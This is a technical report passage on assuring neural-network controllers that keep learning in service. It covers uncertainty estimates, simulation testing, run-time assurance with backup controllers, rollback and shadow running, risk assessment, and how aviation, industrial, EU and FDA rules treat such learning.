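Some of the evidence can come from the aircraft while it flies. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, require proof that a learning controller is highly safe and reliable before it takes on a safety-critical task. Johann Schumann worked on a measure that supplies a current estimate of how uncertain the network's output is. It treats the weights as uncertain quantities whose uncertainty shrinks as relevant data arrive. For a network that is a weighted sum of features,

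variance of the output = noise variance + φ·Cφ

where φ is the vector of current features and C is a matrix that describes the remaining uncertainty in the weights.

The two-feature network discussed earlier has features (1, 0.4) in slow flight and (0.4, 1) in fast flight. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1, the output has a standard deviation of 1.08 in both conditions, ignoring noise. After a long period of fast flight, the output's standard deviation is close to zero for fast flight but still 0.78 for slow flight. A monitor could use this difference to reduce the network's authority when the aircraft slows down, before any tracking error appears.

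After sudden damage, the estimated uncertainty stays too small unless old data lose their influence, because it reflects thousands of readings from the undamaged aircraft. Low uncertainty also does not imply a stable loop, since it may accompany a correction that reduces the tracking error but uses up the stability margin.

### Simulating the learning process

Most evidence about a learning controller comes from simulation. Jacklin describes a sequence that starts on a desktop computer, adds more realistic aerodynamics, then the real flight computer, then a pilot in a moving simulator, and ends in the aircraft. He notes that engineers usually find an acceptable compromise between learning fast and avoiding oscillation only in a detailed simulation.

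A test of a learning controller has to vary the controller's history, in addition to the plant and inputs that a test of a fixed controller can vary.

| What to vary | Example | What a narrower test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Weight, speed, sensor delay | A gain that is safe only at the tested delay |
| Failure | Type, size and moment of failure | Damage in the middle of a turn |
| Input history | Pilot technique, gusts, long quiet periods | Weights that drift during steady flight |
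| Starting weights | Weights left by earlier flights | A poor response by a controller that has already adapted to something else |

Engineers can begin each test run with the weights from the end of an earlier run, so that the tests follow the controller through a simulated working life. Choosing starting weights at random within their limits would include many combinations that never occur and could still miss the common ones.

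Testing each part of an aircraft's behaviour separately can also miss interactions between the parts. Matsutani, Gibson and colleagues studied how well an adaptive controller for a C-5 transport aircraft withstood uncertainty at two flight conditions, treating longitudinal and lateral motion separately. This made the analysis manageable, but it could not reveal an interaction like the one on the F-15, where a frozen tail surface made pitch commands roll the aircraft.

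The time-delay margin, the extra delay that a loop can tolerate, is a useful measurement. For the one-gain plant with a = 1 and a constant gain k, the loop tolerates a total delay of 0.60 seconds at k = 2, 0.28 seconds at k = 5 and 0.12 seconds at k = 12. Because learning changes the gain, the margin depends on when the engineers measure it.

Engineers can freeze the weights at many moments and calculate the delay margin for each. This gives repeatable figures but ignores any further learning. Alternatively, they can leave learning on and lengthen the delay until the loop fails. The extra delay also changes what the controller learns, so the result depends on the disturbance and the length of the run. It is useful only if the engineers report both.

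Random sampling is inefficient at finding rare failures. If a failure occurs in one scenario out of 10,000, 3,000 random runs have a 74% chance of missing it. A worst-case search uses each result to choose the next run. If gusts at one frequency produce a larger peak error than gusts at another, the program tries frequencies near the worse one, and it varies the starting weights and the moment of failure in the same way. The search can quickly find a failure that occurs only in a narrow range of conditions if the peak error rises gradually towards that range. If the error doesn't rise nearby, the search may miss the failure, so finding none is weak evidence that none exists.

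### What 3,000 successful runs show

Suppose that 3,000 independent simulated runs produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting it to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The runs therefore support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.1%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

The figure applies only to the mix of conditions that the engineers sampled. If 1% of the runs included a frozen tail surface, there were only 30 such runs, and the same calculation supports a failure rate below about 9.5% in that condition. The length of the runs matters too. With a learning rate of 10, noise took six or seven minutes to push the one-gain controller past its stability limit, so it could pass 3,000 one-minute tests and still fail on most longer flights.

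The runs must also be independent. If engineers combine 30 sets of starting weights with 100 gusts, they have 3,000 runs but only 30 examples of how earlier learning can affect the controller. If they then change the learning rule, the old results apply to a different process.

Testing alone is an impractical way to demonstrate very low failure rates. Showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, note that researchers established this limitation more than three decades ago. They conclude that assuring a safety-critical network requires some knowledge of its inner workings or control over them, which would restrict the most capable networks. They prefer to design the system so that its safety does not depend on the network.

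### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, a simple verified monitor switches control to a trusted backup if the complex controller brings the plant too close to danger. Suppose a learning controller flies a drone towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and the drone can accelerate or brake at up to 4 metres per second squared.

The monitor measures distance and speed, preferably with sensors that the learning controller cannot affect. It does not need information about what the network has learned. It could check each command before the motors receive it, but Winther and Fredriksen prefer to monitor the plant's state when there is enough time to intervene, because this leaves the learning controller unrestricted until the last safe moment.

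The switching boundary marks that moment. From 2 metres per second, the backup needs

2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 metres

to stop the drone. But switching at 0.5 metres would be too late if the sensors, the monitor and the motors together take 0.2 seconds to respond. In the worst case, the learning controller accelerates towards the wall throughout that time. The drone covers 0.48 metres and reaches 2.8 metres per second, so when the backup takes over, the wall is 2 centimetres away.

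The boundary therefore has to include the distance covered during the delay and the longer stopping distance from the higher speed:

0.48 + 2.8²/(2 × 4) = 1.46 metres

Requiring several bad readings before switching would reduce false alarms but lengthen the delay, which would push the boundary out further.

The backup then takes control, and the command may jump. Kurd and colleagues note in their engine proposal that imposing new limits on a running network can similarly cause a spike in its output, and they suggest smoothing functions to ease the change. However, smoothing takes time. If the drone takes half a second to change evenly from full acceleration towards the wall to full braking, the boundary grows from 1.46 to about 3.0 metres.

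The monitor needs a separate rule for returning control to the learning controller. If it did so as soon as the drone was outside the boundary, control might switch back and forth many times. The monitor can wait until the drone is well clear and has flown steadily for several seconds. Learning should normally stop while the backup is flying, because the errors then result from the backup's commands. Somebody also has to decide whether to restore the same weights, since they may cause the same problem again.

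Winther and Fredriksen apply this arrangement to plants that already have a trusted controller. If the plant also has an independent safety system, as a nuclear power station does, an unreliable network mainly causes unnecessary shutdowns. Otherwise, engineers must prove three claims:

- The monitor detects trouble and transfers control in time.
- The old controller can then keep the plant safe.
- Neither the network nor the monitor can interfere with the old controller.

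Winther and Fredriksen argue that the network can go on learning, because it appears in these claims only as something that might interfere. This is right if the boundary allows for the worst command the actuators can carry out. But learning may still affect how often the monitor has to intervene. A controller that learns to save time or energy may operate closer and closer to the boundary, where a small sensor error matters more.

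The proof that the backup works is hardest to maintain after damage. If the drone loses half its thrust, both the learning controller and the backup can accelerate it at only 2 metres per second squared. If the boundary is still at 1.46 metres, the backup takes over when the drone is 1.02 metres from the wall, but the drone needs 1.44 metres to stop. It therefore hits the wall at about 1.3 metres per second.

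The handover also needs its own tests, because testing the two controllers separately does not cover it. Engineers can start simulations at many points along the boundary, including those with the highest speeds, and vary the running total of errors stored in the backup. They should also test handovers during manoeuvres, handovers with actuators at their limits, and several handovers in quick succession. In Winther and Fredriksen's design, the monitor selects one of the two controllers in every control cycle, so it can switch very rapidly unless the designer adds a dwell time or hysteresis.

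### Freezing, rollback and shadow running

A less drastic response to suspicious behaviour is to freeze the weights and let the network keep controlling the plant. This stops drift and leaves a fixed function whose margins engineers can calculate. But it also preserves whatever the network has learned. If the gain in the one-gain controller has already passed 15.1, freezing it leaves the loop unstable. Freezing during the first seconds after damage may preserve weights that suit neither the undamaged plant nor the damaged one.

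Rollback replaces the current weights with a stored version, but the latest version may be a poor choice. Suppose noise raises the gain of the one-gain controller by 0.25 per second from 11.05, and the computer stores the gain every 5 seconds. The gain passes its limit of 15.1 after about 16 seconds, and an alarm sounds 2 seconds later. The latest stored gain is 14.8. If learning continues after a rollback to that value, the gain passes the limit again in little more than a second. The computer should therefore keep a version that has passed a stability check, even if it is much older.

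Rolling back to an earlier version of the controller is a good remedy when learning has gone wrong on an unchanged plant. But the earlier version was fitted to the plant as it was then, so rollback is a poor remedy if the plant has since changed and the new weights were correct. The tracking error alone may not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

Shadow running is meant to reveal problems before the learned weights can affect the plant. The learning controller receives live measurements and computes commands, but the system only records these commands while a trusted controller runs the plant. This is an easy way to find programming errors, slow calculations and absurd outputs.

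Shadow operation is much weaker as a test of stability. Suppose the shower's trusted controller uses K = 0.17, a learner in shadow has reached K = 0.8, and b is 3. During quiet operation the error is about 0.2 degrees, so the two commands differ by only 0.13 units, which looks harmless. If the learner took over, bK would be 2.4 and each error would be 1.4 times as large as the last. The learner's recorded commands alone cannot show this because they never change the water temperature.

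Running in shadow may also cause a direct learning rule to go wrong. Suppose the trusted controller leaves a steady error of 0.1 degrees, and the learner adds 0.05 units per second to a bias for each degree of error. The learner's corrections never reach the valve, so the error remains and the bias grows by 18 units in an hour. An indirect scheme suits shadow running better, since engineers can compare its predictions with the plant's real response whichever controller controls the plant. But the trusted controller may vary its commands too little to reveal the effect of each command, as the ordinary cooling controllers did in the BCOOLER trials.

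### Checking a network after each update

If the weights change in separate steps, a program can check each new version before it takes control, and the program may not have to repeat the whole proof. Suppose engineers have proved that a network's output never exceeds 4.2 units, and the limit is 5. If the absolute values of the last layer's inputs never add up to more than 8, changing each of that layer's weights by at most d changes the output by at most 8d. The old proof therefore covers any update that keeps these weights within 0.1 of their original values. Larger changes need a new proof, as does any change to earlier layers, because it alters the last layer's inputs.

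This bounds the command, but a small command in the wrong direction can still destabilise a loop. The gain budget of Saccani and colleagues addresses stability directly, but an updated network can pass that check even after the plant has changed. The BCOOLER team's test against known relationships can catch a zero or reversed gain, but only for the relationships on its list.

### Assessing the safeguards together

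A real installation is likely to combine several of these protections, and someone has to judge whether the combination is enough. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) proposes adapting four methods that industrial engineers already use, and takes as its example a small driverless vehicle that carries materials around a factory. The UK's Health and Safety Executive funded the work, but it does not necessarily reflect the regulator's policy.

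In a HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), a team goes through a system with a list of guide words that suggest what might go wrong. Chambers adds words such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". The worksheet entry for drift describes a vehicle whose movements become erratic as its surroundings or equipment change. It recommends detecting drift in real time and adding adaptive control, although adaptive control can itself cause drift, as the learning rules described earlier show.

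FMECA (failure modes, effects and criticality analysis) starts from individual components and multiplies scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The vision system's failure to interpret its surroundings scores 9 × 5 × 7 = 315. Contaminated training data score 8 × 3 × 9 = 216 despite their low likelihood, because they are so hard to detect. A fault tree works backwards from an accident, here a collision, to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

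Layer of protection analysis then estimates whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Chambers assumes that once in ten years, drift causes a navigation error that could lead to a collision. Four safeguards are meant to prevent the collision.

| Safeguard | Chance that it fails when needed |
|---|---|
| The vehicle's own anomaly detector | 0.1 |
| A remote operator who can override the vehicle | 0.1 |
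| A separate laser-based collision avoidance system | 0.01 |
| A hard-wired emergency stop button | 0.1 |

Multiplying these figures by 0.1 events a year gives one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000.

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Chambers warns that the anomaly detector may share the main network's blind spots if both learned from similar data. The remote override and the stop button both depend on a person noticing the problem. Suppose the detector always misses this kind of drift, and an operator who fails to use the override also fails to press the button. The estimate then becomes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one collision in 10,000 years, ten times worse than the target.

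The figures are illustrative, and the assessment leaves out hardware faults. Its most useful contribution is a worksheet on which engineers must write down why they believe each safeguard is independent. For a vehicle that learns in service, the answers may change after the assessment, because the network and its detector can develop new shared errors as they learn from the same data. Chambers cautions that reassessing the risk at fixed intervals, or only after certain events, can miss such changes.

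## What regulators and standards allow

Aviation authorities in Europe and the United States currently have no route to approval for a neural network that learns in flight. The EU's laws on machinery and AI, and the US rules for medical devices, allow some learning after a product is sold if the manufacturer sets the limits beforehand. Laws are binding and drafts are not, while engineers can usually depart from a standard or an authority's guidance if they show that their alternative is as safe.

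### European aviation: frozen at approval

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its guidance on machine learning in a concept paper. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers models that engineers train beforehand and freeze at the time of approval, "but not online learning processes". EASA intends it to help applicants until formal rules exist.

Aviation engineers give each item of software or hardware an assurance level from A to E, with A for items whose failure could destroy the aircraft. For now, EASA will not accept networks trained on labelled examples at levels A or B. A network with wide authority over the tail, like the F-15's, would normally be at one of those levels, so freezing its weights would not be enough for EASA to accept it.

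A run-time monitor may not solve this problem either. In a conventional system, an independent backup can justify a lower assurance level for the component it protects, but EASA does not currently allow this reduction for items inside a machine-learning component.

The formal rules are at an early stage. EASA published its first AI proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The consultation period was three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and a second proposal is meant to connect them to the existing aviation regulations.

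EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that continuous or online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments". Engineers are to retrain the model offline and install each new version through a controlled, documented process, with monitoring in service to detect any decline in performance. Offline retraining comes too late to help after sudden damage.

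EASA released a draft of Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) lists several additions, including reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. Neither addition by itself lifts the exclusion of learning in service. For example, a program can use reinforcement learning to learn by trial and error in a simulator and then enter service with frozen weights.

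### US aviation: learned and learning systems

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has deferred the question of whether controllers may keep learning in service. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, but the roadmap is a strategy and creates no new requirements. It was signed in July 2024, and an FAA (2024) presentation to an advisory committee gives August 2024 as the date of its first official release.

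The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, with new methods for showing compliance. A manufacturer may collect data in service and retrain the network, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. The time this takes limits how often the manufacturer can update the network.

The FAA considers it impossible to qualify every version of a learning AI, so the safety evidence has to cover the learning itself. New regulations might require active monitoring or recurrent certification. Recurrent certification is poorly suited to fast learning. The F-15's networks could change their weights 80 times a second, so an inspection every 100 flight hours would cover one version out of nearly 29 million.

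The FAA gives learning AI a lower priority and wants more research before it starts focused activities. In 2024 it expected learning AI to remain at the "discovery" stage for more than three years, until at least the second half of 2027. It estimated that agreed methods for highly critical learned systems would take three to five years.

Industry is writing its own standard through a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which both produce technical standards for aviation. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists it as still under development and describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. The FAA lists the committee's work as a standard for learned AI, which stops learning before it enters service, so the published standard would probably not provide a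 way to certify systems that keep learning in service. The FAA gives no completion date.

The committee has published a taxonomy, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024). It supplies common terms for later standards and, by design, contains no guidance or safety objectives.

### Industrial safety standards

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a reactor when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the most demanding. Part 3 of the second edition, from 2010, rates software techniques at each level, including two that are similar to learning in service.

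| Level | Dangerous failures per hour in continuous use | AI for fault correction | Dynamic reconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | No recommendation either way | No recommendation either way |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | Not recommended | Not recommended |

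A designer may still use a technique that is "not recommended", but must justify the choice and agree it with the assessor.

Dynamic reconfiguration means moving software functions onto the remaining hardware after a fault, and AI for fault correction means choosing a response to a fault by flexible reasoning. Neither entry was written for neural networks that adjust their weights, but the objection also applies to them, because in all three cases the system that runs after the change may differ from the one engineers tested.

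The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has been preparing a third edition for several years. The 2010 tables remain the reference until the new edition is published.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, directly addresses AI and functional safety. As a technical report, it can offer information but cannot set requirements. It classifies a system by what the AI does and by how well existing safety standards apply to the AI technology.

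The second question matters most for a process plant. If a neural network makes the decisions inside the emergency shutdown system, its errors can disable the protection. If it only adjusts the hydrogen flow, and a separate conventional system can shut the reactor down, the safety function does not depend on the network. The engineers must then show that the shutdown system works independently of the network. They also have to check that the learning controller does not trigger the shutdown system more often than that system's designers assumed.

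The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a three-part technical specification that was still in draft in 2025. A technical specification can contain requirements, but it ranks below a full international standard.

Britain's HSE is also at an early stage in developing its regulatory approach, and Chambers and colleagues present their survey of industrial AI as evidence for that work. HSE staff continue to add cases to the database, which inspectors can search to see whether anyone has reported a similar system.

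### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, a law adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It explicitly covers control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise when the behaviour evolves as intended.

The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The machine must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

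The most important limit on safety functions is that neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during learning.

Suppose a factory robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared and has a scanner that triggers the brakes when a person is 1 metre away. At 1 metre per second, the robot needs half a metre to stop. If it learns to finish its rounds sooner by travelling at 2 metres per second, it needs 2 metres and will hit the person. The scanner still works as it did when the manufacturer tested it, but it triggers the brakes too late for the learned speed. Even if the brakes act without delay, learning must not raise the speed above √(2 × 1 × 1), or about 1.4 metres per second.

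If a machine-learning system itself performs a safety function and its behaviour can evolve, an independent body has to take part in the conformity assessment before the product goes on sale. Learning alone does not bring a controller that only saves energy under this requirement.

### The EU's AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its definition of an AI system includes systems that adapt after deployment, and its requirements for high-risk systems address continued learning in two places.

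Article 15 requires developers to remove or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, which here means biased outputs influencing the system's later input data. Galatolo and Lippi's oscillator had a related problem, because good control left the learning rule without useful data.

Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. For example, the documentation for the one-gain controller might allow the gain to vary between 2 and 12 and explain why the loop stays safe across that range. It would then cover a change from 5 to 8, but not a change to 14.

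This approach can permit learning without requiring the provider to list every future set of weights. It is much harder to use for unforeseen damage, because the provider has to describe in advance both the change and the performance after it.

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and from August 2027 for AI in products covered by other safety laws. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Machinery Regulation therefore starts to apply about a year and a half before the AI Act's requirements for products.

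The 2024 version of the AI Act applied its high-risk requirements directly, in addition to those of the Machinery Regulation, to machinery whose AI safety functions needed an independent assessment. Machine builders objected to this overlap, which became a disputed point in the Omnibus negotiations. Manufacturers should check the consolidated text of the Act's Annex I before relying on the 2024 arrangement.

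Article 108 of the AI Act brings the Act's requirements into aviation through the sector's own rules, and EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to those requirements. The Act's provisions on continued learning therefore do not entitle anyone to fly a learning controller, and EASA's proposal would exclude such controllers.

### A weight update under a US change plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the most developed procedure for approving changes in advance. A 2022 law allows it to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

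A hypothetical insulin pump reads a glucose sensor and sets the dose. It uses a learned weight to scale the dose that corrects high glucose. The FDA authorised the pump with this weight at 1.0, and data from one patient now suggest a value of 1.04.

The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, specifies what may change. Here, the weight may move between 0.8 and 1.2, by at most 0.05 a week. A weight of 1.04 is within these limits. The description must also state whether updates are automatic and whether all pumps receive the same one. This update is automatic and applies to one patient.

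The second part, the modification protocol, covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the installation. The pump collects two weeks of readings and rejects the set if too many are missing. The software then tests the new weight on simulated patients, including some who skip a meal after a dose. It accepts the update only if the predicted time at dangerously low glucose does not increase. After installation, the pump tells the patient about the update and keeps the old weight in case the update has to be reversed.

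The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. Suppose the plan also allows a second weight to raise the same dose by up to 20%. With both weights at their upper limits, the dose would be 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times the original. The manufacturer needs evidence that such a dose is safe, or a limit on the combined increase.

If the patient later needs a weight of 1.3, the plan no longer covers the change.

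The procedure works well for daily or weekly updates, like the retraining of BCOOLER's networks, but poorly for updates made every second. If the simulated test takes ten minutes, a controller that updates every second would produce 600 newer versions before the first result arrived. Because insulin acts over hours, the latest second of readings would also contain almost no information about the effect of the latest update.

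A manufacturer could try to make the learning rule itself the planned change and prove that every path the weight can take within its limits is safe. The evidence would then concern the learning process, as the FAA expects for learning AI. The manufacturer could present this proof in the change plan, but the proof would be no easier to obtain.

### A ban or a permission with limits

A ban on learning in service is easy to enforce, because an inspector can compare the installed weights with the approved ones. It also lets evidence accumulate across a fleet. If 1,000 aircraft fly the same frozen controller for 1,000 hours each, they provide a million hours of experience with that controller. When each aircraft learns separately, the controllers diverge, and each has only its own 1,000 hours of experience. On the F/A-18, the learned values differed even between two pilots flying the same software.

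Accident investigators also benefit, because they know which function was in control. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that the behaviour of AI in aircraft must be traceable throughout its life. To meet this demand, a learning controller would have to record its weights along with the flight data.

*Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, a summary by the IET, a professional body for engineers, acknowledges that current verification methods give less assurance for AI than for traditional software. As an alternative, it mentions setting safety boundaries within which the AI may operate. It says adaptation may be desirable if confidence in safety is maintained.

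The main drawback of a ban on learning in service is that controllers could not adapt after damage. As a hypothetical example, if severe damage occurs once in 10 million flight hours, and half of the damaged aircraft are lost with a fixed controller but only a fifth with a learning controller, learning would save three aircraft per 100 million hours.

If the controller learns all the time, it must cause fewer than three losses per 100 million hours of ordinary flight to be worth having. Failure rates this low are impractical to demonstrate by testing alone.

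The requirement becomes more realistic if the weights stay frozen until a monitor detects damage. Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm once in 100,000 hours, and learning destroys a healthy aircraft in one of every 1,000 false alarms. Learning would then cause one loss per 100 million hours, a third of the number of aircraft it saves. The 3,000 successful runs discussed earlier would support the figure of one in 1,000.

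These figures would still not meet the usual standard for airliners, which is less than one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours. A designer cannot justify losses a system causes by counting the losses it prevents elsewhere. To meet the standard, false alarms would have to be ten times rarer. The monitor would also have to recognise real damage within a second or two, and learning would start from weights not trained on the damaged aircraft.

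The benefit of learning in service is the least certain figure. On the F-15, learning helped after the loss of stability but gave mixed results with the frozen stabilator. Learning should also be compared with the best alternative that does not learn in service, such as a set of controllers prepared for different failures or a network with fixed weights that adapts through its memory.

The FAA's research topics include a similar question about run-time assurance: if a backup can guarantee safety, why is it not the primary controller? On an undamaged aircraft, the learning controller may save energy or fly more accurately. The question is harder to answer after damage. If the backup can still land the aircraft, learning adds less than its supporters hope. If the backup can't, the safety guarantee is lost when it matters most.

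A ban also needs a careful definition. Rules written for machine-learning models would not have covered the X-15's MH-96 adaptive controller, and a ban on changing weights would not cover networks with frozen weights that adapt through their memory. A rule aimed at the hazard would limit how far and how fast a controller's response may change, whatever the mechanism.

Limits of this kind are a reasonable basis for permission in a building's cooling system that has independent protection and a good conventional controller in reserve. For airliners, the evidence supports keeping the exclusion for now. The FAA suggests gaining early experience with AI on experimental aircraft and small drones. Those flights could provide the missing comparison by subjecting a learning controller and the best fixed alternative to the same sudden damage.
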